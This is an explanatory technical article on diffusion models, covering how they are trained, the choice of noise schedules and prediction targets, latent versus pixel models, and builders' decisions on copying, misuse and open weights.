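# Diffusion models: how they are built, and how to check them for copying, misuse and control

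## What a diffusion model is and what its builder has to decide

A diffusion model is a machine-learning model that generates new images, video, sound or molecular structures after training on real examples of them. In training, a computer adds random noise to the examples and adjusts a neural network until it can estimate the originals from the noisy versions. To generate something new, the computer starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise each time. Researchers developed the method between 2015 and 2021. It reached a wide public in August 2022 with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. *Veo*, a Google DeepMind technical report on a video generator, calls diffusion the "de facto standard approach" for generating images, audio and video.

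### Learning a distribution from examples

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, the size the first Stable Diffusion was built for, has three brightness values for each pixel, or 786,432 numbers. Almost every list of that length looks like static. Only a tiny fraction look like photographs or drawings, and the builder wants a model that produces new lists of that kind.

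Statisticians assume that the training examples come from an unknown probability distribution, called the data distribution. For images and sound, this distribution is continuous, meaning that each number in an example can change by an arbitrarily small amount. Words come from a fixed vocabulary, so diffusion methods for text need different mathematics. A model has learned the distribution when its samples appear with about the same frequencies as real data would.

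Suppose the data consist of two numbers, −1 and +1, equally common. A good model returns each about half the time. A histogram can do this without a neural network. It divides the number line into bins and counts the examples in each. This doesn't work for images. With only ten bins for each of the 786,432 numbers in an image, the histogram would have 10 to the power 786,432 cells, and five billion training images would leave almost all of them empty. An image model therefore has to infer from its training examples which other images are plausible.

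Another obstacle is calculating the probabilities. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network can easily give every image a positive number for its plausibility, but turning these numbers into probabilities means dividing them by their total over all possible images, which no computer can work out. Diffusion models avoid this problem by learning the score, which is the slope, or gradient, of the log-density of noisy data. It points from any image towards more probable ones. Dividing by the unknown total shifts the log-density by the same amount everywhere, so it does not change the slope.

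The number of examples is also finite, which is why copying is a concern. A model that only returned its training examples would fit them perfectly. That is the right behaviour if −1 and +1 really are the only possible values, but with photographs the model would just be an inefficient way to store them. The builder wants the distribution the examples came from, but nobody can inspect it, and the training procedure uses only the examples.

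### Adding noise and taking it away

Noising requires no learning. The computer mixes a training image with Gaussian noise, which is an independent random draw from a bell curve for each number in the list. The result is called a noised sample. A little noise makes the picture look grainy, more noise leaves only the large shapes, and by the end no trace of the original is visible. A rule called the noise schedule sets the proportions of image and noise at each stage.

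The denoiser is the neural network that reverses the noising process. Given a noised sample and the noise level, it estimates either the clean image or the noise, since each determines the other. The training program adds the noise itself, so the correct answer is always known, and it can make any number of training examples from the same picture.

The two-number dataset shows why one denoising step is not enough. Suppose the denoiser receives the value 0.3. If the noise was light, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the original was almost certainly +1, and the best estimate (the one with the smallest average squared error) is 0.997. If the noise was heavy, with a standard deviation of 2, then 0.3 is weak evidence about the original. The best estimate is about 0.07, which never occurs in the data because it is an average of the two possible originals, weighted by how likely each is. For images,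 a single step from heavy noise gives an average of many possible pictures, which is blurry.

The sampler, the procedure that turns pure noise into a new sample, therefore moves only part of the way towards each estimate, then applies the denoiser again at a slightly lower noise level. Early steps settle the overall layout and later ones the detail. Running the network so many times makes generation slow, but it also lets the builder steer the result at every step, for instance towards a written prompt.

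Many systems save computation by running the whole diffusion process in a latent space, a compressed representation from which a separate network rebuilds the full picture. The first Stable Diffusion compressed each picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a 48-fold reduction.

### Where the method came from

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the method in 2015, borrowing from the physics of systems that drift towards equilibrium, such as ink spreading through water. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a similar method by a different route, training a network to estimate the score at many noise levels. Jonathan Ho and colleagues showed in 2020 that a very simple training task, predicting the noise, produced high-quality images. In a paper presented in 2021, Song and colleagues joined the two lines of work by treating noising as a continuous process, governed by a differential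 equation that one can run backwards.

A third approach, flow matching, followed in 2022. It trains a network to predict the velocity at which a sample should move from noise to data. Lai and colleagues, who include Song and Ermon, regard the three approaches as mathematically equivalent descriptions of one process, so a "flow model" trained on Gaussian noise raises much the same questions as a diffusion model.

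Researchers in Munich and Heidelberg developed latent diffusion in 2021. Stable Diffusion, built on it with computing power from Stability AI, came out on 22 August 2022. It could run on an ordinary gaming computer, while rivals such as DALL-E and Midjourney ran only on their owners' servers.

### How other generators differ

A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other. One turns noise into an image in a single pass, and the other is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Sampling is fast and the images can be very good, but training is notoriously unstable. Training a diffusion model, by contrast, is an ordinary regression problem.

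A variational autoencoder learns to compress each image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. Decoding a random code gives a new sample. These samples tend to be blurry because, as in the earlier example with two numbers, the best reconstruction for several images that share a code is their average. Lai and colleagues describe a diffusion model as a related design with many layers, in which a fixed noising process replaces the learned compression.

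Autoregressive generators produce their output one piece at a time, each piece depending on those before it, as chatbots do with text. They give exact probabilities for their outputs, but having to generate in a fixed order limits their speed. A diffusion model instead refines the whole image at once.

Real systems mix these methods. Stable Diffusion uses a variational autoencoder for its compression step, and some builders add adversarial training to a diffusion model.

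### Which systems use diffusion in 2026

Google's dedicated video generator, Veo 3, applies latent diffusion jointly to compressed video and compressed sound. Its successor, Veo 3.1 Lite, is based on Veo 3 (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google's dedicated music generator, Lyria 3, also uses latent diffusion, according to its model card, *Lyria 3* (Google DeepMind, 2026), which applies to later versions too.

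Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) traces the German company's team back to latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion. Black Forest Labs is similarly open about its approach. Its *FLUX 3* (2026) uses the heading "multimodal flow models" to present its model, which was trained jointly on images, video and audio. The company's *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) announced the newest model in the family, which appeared on 3 December.

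OpenAI discloses less about how its image generators work. In 2025 it described the one in GPT-4o as autoregressive. When Images 2.0 came out in 2026, the company declined to say whether the model was diffusion, autoregressive or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers training data, safeguards and watermarking but doesn't state the generation method. This omission matters because OpenAI's users generate so many images, 4 billion a week according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

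Google is no clearer about whether its Gemini-based generators use diffusion. The architecture entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) only refers to the underlying language model, Gemini 3 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) follows the same pattern. Google measures the image output in tokens, the units that autoregressive models produce, but this is at most a hint that the generators are autoregressive, since a system could produce tokens first and then use diffusion to turn them into pixels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes its video generator as "transformer-based", which doesn't settle the question because a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, can also serve as a denoiser. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists newer versions of both product lines, Nano Banana 2.1 (October 2026)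 and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (November 2026).

The clear examples of diffusion being used for proteins are older, so we can't infer from them what the leading protein generators of 2026 use. RFdiffusion, which David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published in 2023, designs protein backbones by denoising. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, uses a diffusion component to place atoms when it predicts a structure.

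Anyone assessing a system whose design is undisclosed can still examine its outputs, for example by searching them for copied pictures. Tests that depend on the denoiser or the noise level are suitable only for systems known to have them.

### Open weights, and why researchers test Stable Diffusion 1.4

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Open weights are ones that anyone can download, run and modify. Closed weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send a prompt and get back a picture.

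FLUX 3 Image Klein, a model with 5.6 billion parameters, is a current example of open weights. Black Forest Labs offers a base version for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026). The company says some versions run on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. As a middle option, Black Forest Labs also licenses FLUX weights to companies to fine-tune on their own data and run on their own machines.

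The difference matters for safety. A developer who keeps the weights closed can check every request and picture, as OpenAI does for Images 2.5, and can change the checks at any time. Someone who has downloaded the weights can skip the checks or fine-tune the model on material the developer excluded.

Open weights also let outsiders do research, and much of the published safety work on image generators concerns one old model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in August 2022. Its weights and training data were both open. The data came from LAION-5B, a list of about five billion links to web images with their captions, compiled by the German non-profit LAION. The last rounds of training used about 600 million of these images, selected by a program that predicted how much people would like them. LAION withdrew the list in late 2023 after researchers found links to illegal images in it.

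A study of copying needs this combination so that researchers can generate pictures in bulk and then look for matches among the images the model trained on. Studies of safeguards mainly need the weights, so that researchers can alter the model and then try to undo the change. Current commercial developers describe their data far more loosely. Google DeepMind describes the training data for Lyria 3 only as "audio data" with text captions, and OpenAI lists the public internet, partners, users and its own trainers as sources.

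The drawback of Stable Diffusion 1.4 is its age. Its denoiser has 860 million parameters, less than a sixth of FLUX 3 Image Klein's total, and by version 3 Stable Diffusion had moved to another type of network and to flow matching. A result on version 1.4 shows what can happen in a diffusion model, but finding out how often it happens in a newer model requires testing that model.

### The builder's decisions

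Someone who sets out to build and release a diffusion model faces roughly these choices, in this order:

1. Which harmful material to remove from the data. This has to happen before training, although its effect shows only afterwards.
2. How to prepare the remaining data so as to limit memorisation, the ability of a trained model to reproduce particular training examples.
3. Whether to work on raw pixels or in a latent space, and which noise schedule to use.
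4. What the denoiser should estimate, how much its errors at each noise level should count in training, and when to stop training, which also affects memorisation.
5. Which sampler to use and how many steps to allow it, since each step costs another pass through the network.
6. How strongly a prompt, a sketch or people's preferences should steer the output. The guidance scale, a number that sets how hard the sampler pushes towards the prompt, is the most familiar control.
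7. How to search the finished model for copies. A copy is a generated sample that matches one training example more closely than a stated threshold allows, so the builder has to choose the threshold as well.
8. How to block harmful output that the model can still produce. One option is concept erasure, which changes the weights so that the model no longer generates a chosen subject, style or kind of content.
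9. Whether to release the weights openly, license them or keep them closed.
10. How to mark the output, for example with a watermark, a hidden signal that a detector can find later.

Three safety questions recur throughout the list: whether the model copies its training data, whether people can misuse it (including people who have the weights and are willing to retrain it), and whether it follows instructions. The third question concerns safety as well as quality because some safeguards are themselves instructions, such as a request to leave nudity out of a picture, and they work only if the output follows them.

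## Choosing how noise is added

Adding noise involves no learning, but a poor rule for adding it can make the finished model worse. Stable Diffusion, up to version 2.1, could not produce a plain black picture on request because of a small error at the end of its noise schedule.

### From one step to any noise level

The forward process is the rule that turns a clean example x_0 into noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set it up as a Markov chain, a sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. Step t shrinks the current sample slightly and adds fresh Gaussian noise:

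x_t = √(1 − beta_t) · x_(t−1) + √beta_t · epsilon_t

Here beta_t, a number between 0 and 1, is the variance of the noise added at step t. Shrinking x_(t−1) before adding the noise keeps the total variance from growing. If x_(t−1) has variance 1, then x_t also has variance (1 − beta_t) + beta_t = 1.

Training would be slow if the computer had to run 900 steps to make one sample at step 900, but there is a shortcut. Substituting the first step into the second gives

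x_2 = √((1 − beta_1)(1 − beta_2)) · x_0 + √(beta_1(1 − beta_2)) · epsilon_1 + √beta_2 · epsilon_2

The two noise terms are independent Gaussians, so together they make one Gaussian whose variance is the sum of theirs: beta_1(1 − beta_2) + beta_2, which equals 1 − (1 − beta_1)(1 − beta_2). The same substitution works at every later step, so one jump reaches any noise level:

x_t = alpha_t x_0 + sigma_t epsilon

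with alpha_t² = (1 − beta_1)(1 − beta_2) … (1 − beta_t) and sigma_t² = 1 − alpha_t². (Many papers write alpha-bar_t for alpha_t².)

Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with beta rising in equal increments from 0.0001 to 0.02. They kept the values small so that each reverse step would also be roughly Gaussian. The 1,000 betas add up to 10.05, and because the logarithm of 1 − beta is slightly below −beta, the logarithms add up to −10.12. This makes alpha_T² equal to e^(−10.12), or about 0.00004, so the last noised sample contains each original number at 0.64% of its size.

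### The two-number dataset

The dataset from the introduction, −1 and +1 with equal probability, makes this visible. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Noising turns each of the two values into a bell curve, one centred at −alpha_t and the other at +alpha_t, both with standard deviation sigma_t. Near step 207 of the linear schedule, alpha is 0.8 and sigma is 0.6, so the density of noised samples is

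p(x) = ½ N(x; −0.8, 0.36) + ½ N(x; +0.8, 0.36)

where N(x; m, v) is the bell curve with mean m and variance v. This is a pair of overlapping bumps centred at −0.8 and +0.8. The density is about 0.34 at each centre and dips to 0.27 at zero. The bumps merge into a single hump once alpha falls below sigma, at about step 260. By step 1,000 the centres are at ±0.006 and the density is practically a standard bell curve, which is why a sampler can start from pure noise.

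### Signal-to-noise ratio and continuous time

*Variational Diffusion Models* (Kingma, Salimans and colleagues, 2021) defines the signal-to-noise ratio as SNR(t) = alpha_t² / sigma_t². In the two-number example, it falls from 0.64/0.36 = 1.78 at step 207 to 1 where the bumps merge, and to 0.00004 at the end.

This ratio matters more than alpha and sigma separately, because multiplying a sample by a known constant changes its scale but not the information it contains. Dividing the example by 0.8 puts the bumps at ±1 with a standard deviation of 0.75, but leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged. Researchers use both variance-preserving processes, which keep alpha² + sigma² at 1, and variance-exploding processes, which fix alpha at 1 and let sigma grow.

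Making the steps ever smaller and more numerous turns the chain into a stochastic differential equation, the form that Song and colleagues introduced in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020). For small beta, √(1 − beta) is close to 1 − beta/2, so the variance-preserving chain becomes

dx = −½ beta(t) x dt + √beta(t) dw

where dw is a Gaussian increment with variance dt. The first term shrinks the sample and the second adds noise. The variance-exploding equation has only a noise term. If time runs from 0 to 1, the linear schedule corresponds to beta(t) = 0.1 + 19.9t, and alpha² ends at e^(−10.05), about 0.000043, close to the chain's value. The continuous form frees the builder from a fixed list of 1,000 noise levels.

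Kingma and colleagues proved that, in continuous time, their bound on how probable the model makes the data depends on the noise schedule only through the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at its two ends. The rest of the schedule still affects training, because training estimates the bound from random draws of the time t, and the schedule determines how often each noise level comes up. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) therefore treats schedule design as a problem of importance sampling, which means choosing where to take random draws so that the estimate is least noisy. Most image models train on a simpler loss than this bound, so for them the schedule also changes how much each noise level counts in the loss.

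### Four schedules

The linear schedule destroys small images too early. By its halfway point alpha² is already down to 0.08. Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, found that a model for 64 by 64 images could skip up to 20% of the reverse process with little harm, so the noisiest steps were contributing almost nothing. Their cosine schedule sets alpha² directly:

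alpha_t² = f(t)/f(0), where f(t) = cos²( (t/T + s)/(1 + s) · π/2 ) and s = 0.008

This leaves alpha² at 0.49 halfway through, and the two bumps merge near step 496 of 1,000 instead of step 260. The offset s makes the first steps add enough noise for the network to detect.

Researchers usually compare image quality using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. On 64 by 64 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the cosine schedule improved FID from 31.3 to 27.0. On the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10, it made FID slightly worse, from 2.90 to 3.05, although the model's likelihood improved.

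Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, dropped the shrinking and used x = x_0 + sigma · epsilon, with sigma itself as the clock. They also separated two choices that earlier schedules had tied together. For sampling with N noise levels, they take

sigma_i = ( 80^(1/7) + i/(N−1) · (0.002^(1/7) − 80^(1/7)) )^7, for i from 0 to N−1

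The noise levels run from 80 down to 0.002, and the middle one is about 2.5, whereas even spacing would put it at 40. An exponent of 3 makes the numerical error roughly equal at every step, but exponents from 5 to 10 gave better images, which suggests that errors at low noise harm the images most.

For training, "Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models" draws the natural logarithm of sigma, the noise level, from a normal distribution with mean −1.2 and standard deviation 1.2, so about 95% of draws of sigma fall between 0.03 and 3.2. Training outside that range brings little gain, because very faint noise is hard to detect and hardly matters, and under very heavy noise the best estimate of the clean image is close to the dataset average.

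Flow matching uses the straight line between data and noise:

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t · epsilon

Along each line the velocity is constant, epsilon − x_0. (Some papers, including *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026), run time the other way, from noise at 0 to data at 1.) Straight paths are attractive because a sampler could follow a truly straight one in a single step. However, the lines cross. From a noise value of 0.3, one line leads to +1 and another to −1. The network can return only one velocity at each point, so it learns the average of the velocities there. As *The Curse of Conditions* (2025) explains, the learned paths are therefore often curved even though every training path is straight.

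The largest comparison among these sources suggests that the straight line alone was not an improvement. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) trained 61 combinations of path, loss and training noise on two datasets and ranked them under 24 test conditions. The straight line with t drawn uniformly had an average rank of 5.67, worse than the 2.88 of the older Stable Diffusion schedule with noise prediction. Drawing t more often from the middle of the range improved the straight line's average rank to 1.54, the best result. Its lead was widest when the sampler took only five steps.

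These formulas came largely from trial and error, and Nichol and Dhariwal describe their use of a squared cosine as arbitrary. *Noise Schedule Design for Diffusion Models* (Srikant, 2026) has since given them some theoretical support. Srikant minimised an upper bound on the sampling error and, under extra assumptions about the data, derived the functional forms that practitioners use.

### Why larger pictures need more noise

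Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, while the noise on each is independent. Averaging a 2 by 2 block therefore barely changes the signal but halves the standard deviation of the noise, which quadruples the SNR. Shrinking a 512 by 512 picture to 64 by 64 averages 8 by 8 blocks, which multiplies the SNR by 64. A noised sample with an SNR of 1.78 per pixel has an SNR of about 114 after this shrinking, and its layout is then easy to see.

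A schedule designed for small images thus leaves the layout of a large one visible for most of the process, so the layout has to be generated in a short part of sampling. *Simple diffusion* (Hoogeboom, Heek and Salimans, 2023) corrected this by multiplying the SNR at every t by (64/d)² for images d pixels wide. On 256 by 256 ImageNet pictures, FID fell from 7.65 with the ordinary cosine schedule to 3.94, and to 3.76 when 32 replaced 64 in the formula. *On the Importance of Noise Scheduling for Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2023) also found that larger images need noisier schedules, and achieved the same effect by scaling down the pixel values without changing the schedule.

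On the straight line, the equivalent correction moves each time t to a noisier one:

t′ = a·t / (1 + (a − 1)·t)

In theory, a is the square root of the ratio between the two pixel counts. The derivation assumes an image of one flat colour, so Esser and colleagues chose the value by asking people which images they preferred. They settled on a = 3 for 1,024 by 1,024 images, which moves t = 0.5 to t = 0.75 and cuts the SNR at that step from 1 to 1/9.

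Such rules can fail at image sizes they were not designed for. FLUX.1, an earlier model from Black Forest Labs, raises its shift setting linearly with the number of image patches, from 0.5 at 256 patches to 1.15 at 4,096. *TIDE* (2026) reports that extending this line to images of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels gives a setting of about 11.5 and severely degrades the pictures. A logarithmic rule avoided the problem.

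### The signal left at the last step

The sampler starts from pure noise, so the denoiser should be trained on pure noise at the last noising step. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that the common schedules still leave some of the image at that step.

| Schedule | Signal and noise | SNR at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | beta rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 | 0.00004 |
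| Stable Diffusion up to 2.1, and SDXL | √beta rises evenly from √0.00085 to √0.012 | 0.0047 |
| Cosine | alpha² follows a squared cosine, beta capped at 0.999 | 0.000000002 |
| Variance-exploding, sigma up to 80 | alpha = 1 | 0.00016 |
| Straight line | alpha = 1 − t, sigma = t | 0 |

Stable Diffusion's last noised sample is 0.068 x_0 + 0.998 epsilon. That much noise hides any single number, but the average over a whole picture is still detectable. Suppose all 4,096 numbers in one layer of the compressed picture are +1. After noising, their average is about 0.068, and the noise in that average has a standard deviation of 0.998/√4,096, or about 0.016, so the signal is more than four standard deviations from zero.

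In training, the denoiser learns to infer overall brightness from the average of its input. In generation, that average is always close to zero, so the picture comes out with medium brightness whatever the prompt asks for. Some samplers made this worse by skipping the last noise step. When using ten steps out of 1,000, they began at step 901. The linear schedule leaves a smaller signal of 0.006 in the average. This is harmless at 32 by 32 pixels, where the noise in the average is much larger (0.031), but not at 512 by 512, where the noise is only 0.002.

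Lin and colleagues repair the schedule by keeping the first alpha, lowering the last to zero and rescaling those in between. The sampler must then start at the last step, and the network must estimate something other than the noise, since its input at that step is pure noise. After they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 this way, it produced proper blacks and whites. Its FID was 21.66, compared with 22.96 for a control model trained on the same data without the changes. That gain is modest, and the paired example pictures are more persuasive evidence.

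Offset noise, a popular alternative, adds the same random shift to every position in a layer, so the average no longer indicates the brightness. This makes dark and bright pictures possible, but they can be darker or brighter than real ones.

Heavier noise also works. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) describes a commercial model trained with a maximum sigma of 20,000, although its developers found that somewhere between 136 and 317 was enough for 832 × 1,216 pixel pictures. This fits the calculation above. The compressed picture has 104 × 152 = 15,808 positions, so the noise in its average is as large as a signal of 1 when sigma is about 126. Stable Diffusion's original schedule stopped at the equivalent of a sigma of 14.6.

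A builder can check for the flaw by requesting a solid black picture and a solid white one and measuring their average brightness.

### Pixels or latent space

The other early choice is whether to add noise to raw pixels or in a latent space. In Stable Diffusion, the autoencoder's encoder compresses a 512 × 512 × 3 image into a 64 × 64 × 4 latent, and its decoder turns the latent back into an image after sampling.

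Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, tested how far to compress pictures. They trained models of equal size for the same number of steps, reducing each side of the picture by factors from 1 (raw pixels) to 32. Models with factors of 1 and 2 learned slowly, and a factor of 32 lost too much information. Factors from 4 to 16 gave the best balance, and after two million steps the model with a factor of 8 had an FID 38 points better than the pixel model.

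The denoiser cannot restore what the encoder discards. Esser and colleagues measured this loss by compressing and rebuilding real pictures. With four layers, as in the first Stable Diffusion, the rebuilt pictures had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.1 decibels, a typical error of about 14 brightness levels out of 255. Sixteen layers raised the ratio to 28.6 decibels, an error of about 9 levels, but gave the denoiser a harder task, which larger models handle better. Fine detail suffers most. *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Flow Matching* (2023) shows clear artefacts when the autoencoder rebuilds 128 by 128 pictures, and fewer at higher resolutions. The loss also affects tests for copying. A latent model that has memorised a picture perfectly still returns the decoder's version of it, so a search for exact pixel matches would miss the copy.

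Pixel models' early disadvantage may have come partly from the noise schedule. With a noisier schedule and a redesigned network, Hoogeboom and colleagues' pixel model reached an FID of 3.76 on 256 by 256 ImageNet pictures, against 10.56 for a latent model by Rombach and colleagues, both without guidance. The models differ in more than the schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but it shows that pixel models can compete on quality if the builder has enough computing power.

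Interest in working directly on pixels has since revived. *PixelDiT* (2025) argues that autoencoders smooth textures, shift colours, and take extra computation to train and run. Builders who already have a latent model can keep most of it. *Decoding Without a Decoder* (2026) retrains only the last few blocks of the denoiser to output pixels directly, which takes less computation than converting the whole network to work on pixels.

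## Training the network to remove noise

Once the builder has chosen a noise schedule, training the denoiser is a long series of small exercises.

### One training step

Ho and colleagues repeat these steps until the network stops improving:

1. Draw a clean example x_0 at random from the training set.
2. Draw a step t, with every value from 1 to 1,000 equally likely.
3. Draw standard Gaussian noise epsilon, one value for each number in the example.
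4. Mix the two: x_t = alpha_t x_0 + sigma_t epsilon.
5. Give x_t and t to the network, which returns an estimate of the noise, written epsilon_θ.
6. Compute the squared error |epsilon − epsilon_θ|², added up over all the numbers in the example.
7. Change every weight in the network slightly, in the direction that lowers this error.

One network handles all the noise levels, so it receives t along with the noised sample. In practice, the computer processes hundreds of examples at once. It also keeps a running average of the weights, which usually gives better samples than the latest weights.

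Suppose the computer draws x_0 = +1 from the two-number dataset, step 207 (where alpha is 0.8 and sigma is 0.6) and a noise value of −0.5. The noised sample is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the correct answer is −0.5. Another time, at the same step, the computer draws x_0 = −1 and a noise value of 2.167, which also gives 0.5. The network receives the same input both times, so it gives the same answer. The answer with the smallest average squared error is the average of the two noise values, weighted by how often each occurs with this input. The +1 case accounts for 90.2% of the noised samples at 0.5, so the average is −0.239.

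### The loss as a bound on probability

The link between guessing noise well and learning the data distribution is not obvious. Ho and colleagues connected the two through a variational bound, which is easier to compute than the quantity the builder wants to minimise and is never below it.

The model generates an example by starting from pure noise and drawing each x_(t−1) from a bell curve. The network sets the mean of this curve, and the builder fixes its variance, v_t, in advance. Finding the probability that this procedure produces a particular training image would mean adding up the probabilities of all the noisy paths that lead to it. The bound replaces this sum with one term per step. Each term measures how far the model's reverse step is from the true one, which is a known bell curve when x_0 is given, as it is in training.

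With the variances fixed, only the distance between the two means matters. The true mean is

( x_t − (beta_t / sigma_t) · epsilon ) / √(1 − beta_t)

The network already has x_t, so the noise is the only thing it needs to estimate. Putting its estimate into the same formula and subtracting gives the term for each step, apart from a constant:

beta_t² / ( 2 v_t (1 − beta_t) sigma_t² ) · |epsilon − epsilon_θ|²

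This is the squared error from the training step, multiplied by a weight that depends only on the noise level.

### The same loss from the score

Yang Song and Stefano Ermon's route began from the score, the gradient of the log-density of noised samples. A network cannot learn it by direct comparison because nobody knows the density. For a single known x_0, however, the noised samples form a bell curve centred at alpha x_0, and its score is simple:

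−(x_t − alpha x_0) / sigma² = −epsilon / sigma

The score of the whole noised dataset at x_t is the average of these individual scores, weighted by the probability that each example produced x_t. A network trained with squared error to output −epsilon/sigma learns this average, and therefore the true score, a result known as denoising score matching. If the network's score is written as −epsilon_θ/sigma, the squared error becomes |epsilon − epsilon_θ|² / sigma².

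Both derivations thus lead to the error in the noise estimate and differ only in how much each noise level counts. For the linear schedule, with v_t equal to beta_t, the weights are:

| Step | sigma | Variational bound | Score matching | Simple loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.27 | about 4,500 | 1 |
| 207 | 0.6 | 0.006 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.010 | 1.0 | 1 |

The simple loss is the one in the training step, with no weighting. On CIFAR-10, Ho and colleagues got a better FID with the simple loss (3.17) than by training on the true bound (13.51). Training on the bound gave a slightly better likelihood, 3.70 bits per number against 3.75. But more than half of those bits describe details too small to see, and the bound gives step 2, which involves such details, about 46 times the weight of step 207.

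### The exact answer for a finite training set

A training set is a finite list, so one can work out what a perfect network would return. Karras and colleagues give the derivation. At a given x_t, each training example x_i contributes to the loss in proportion to

w_i = exp( −|x_t − alpha x_i|² / (2 sigma²) )

The network must choose one output D that minimises the sum of w_i |D − x_i|². Setting the derivative to zero gives

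D(x_t) = (w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + …) / (w_1 + w_2 + …)

The best estimate of the clean example is therefore a weighted average of the training examples, in which those nearest to the noised sample count most. For the two-number dataset, the factors common to both weights cancel, which leaves

D(x_t) = tanh( alpha x_t / sigma² )

At x_t = 0.5 this is tanh(0.4/0.36) = 0.804. The noise estimate is (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.804)/0.6 = −0.239, as before, and the score is 0.239/0.6 = 0.399. The positive sign means the density rises towards +0.8, the centre of the nearer bump.

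For pictures the average is much more lopsided. Suppose two CIFAR-10 images, each with 3,072 numbers between −1 and +1, differ by 0.5 in a typical number. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to one of them makes it hard to recognise, but the other image's weight is still smaller by a factor of roughly e^384, so the average is just the original training image. A sampler that used this exact optimum would reproduce training examples, so a useful model has to fall short of it.

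### Clean example, noise, velocity or score

The network can predict the clean image x_0 or the velocity v instead of the noise epsilon. Since x_t is known, an estimate of any one of these determines the other two. With the straight-line path of flow matching, x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t epsilon, the velocity is v = epsilon − x_0.

| Network output | Clean example | Noise | Error in the clean example per unit of output error |
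|---|---|---|---|
| Clean example x_0 | x_0 | (x_t − alpha x_0) / sigma | 1 |
| Noise epsilon | (x_t − sigma epsilon) / alpha | epsilon | sigma / alpha |
| Score s | (x_t + sigma² s) / alpha | −sigma s | sigma² / alpha |
| Velocity v (straight line) | x_t − t v | x_t + (1 − t) v | t |

Dividing the noised sample by 0.8 + 0.6 puts the example on the straight line, with x_t = 0.357 at t = 0.43. The velocity is −0.239 − 0.804, or about −1.04. Subtracting 0.43 times the velocity from 0.357 gives 0.804, the same clean estimate as before.

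Flow matching therefore changes the training step in only two ways. It mixes x_0 and epsilon along the straight line, and it compares the network's output with epsilon − x_0.

The last column of the table shows where the targets stop being interchangeable. At the end of Stable Diffusion's original schedule, sigma/alpha is 14.6, so any error in the noise estimate becomes 14.6 times larger in the clean estimate. At pure noise, alpha is zero and the conversion fails. Converting a velocity estimate to a clean estimate never magnifies the error. Clean-data prediction is weak when little noise is left, because computing the velocity from a clean estimate means dividing by t, which is then small and magnifies errors.

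### U-Nets and transformers

Most denoisers are either U-Nets or transformers. A U-Net passes the image through convolutions, small filters that slide across it, while shrinking it in stages to capture the layout, and then enlarges it again. Skip connections carry fine detail directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Ho and colleagues used a U-Net with an attention layer at 16 by 16 resolution, which lets distant parts of the picture influence each other. A transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and lets every token exchange information with all the others in every layer. Transformers are easier to enlarge and can use improvements developed for language models, but a plain one has no skip connection from input to output, so each token has to hold all the information needed about its patch.

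### Predicting clean data directly

Noise prediction became the standard partly because Ho and colleagues found in early experiments that predicting the clean image gave worse samples. Velocity prediction later became standard in flow models such as Stable Diffusion 3. In November 2025, Li and He's *Back to Basics* argued for a return to predicting clean images. Their model, JiT ("Just image Transformers"), is a plain transformer that works on raw pixels.

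In the main test, each patch of a 256 by 256 ImageNet picture held 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, the same as the width of the network's tokens. The same network was trained to predict the clean image, the velocity or the noise, always with the loss measured on the velocity. FID, where lower is better, was 8.62 for clean images, 96.53 for velocity and 372.38 for noise. Changing the loss or the noise levels did not fix the poor results for velocity and noise. With 64 by 64 pictures and patches of 48 numbers, the three scores were nearly equal, at 3.55, 3.46 and 3.63.

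Li and He attribute the failure to the fact that noise, unlike real images, fills the whole space of possible pixel values. A network that has to output noise must therefore preserve every detail of its input. *PixelU* (2026) makes the same point in terms of spatial frequency. Photographs contain little energy at the finest scales, so a clean-image target is almost smooth at those scales, while a velocity target contains noise at full strength.

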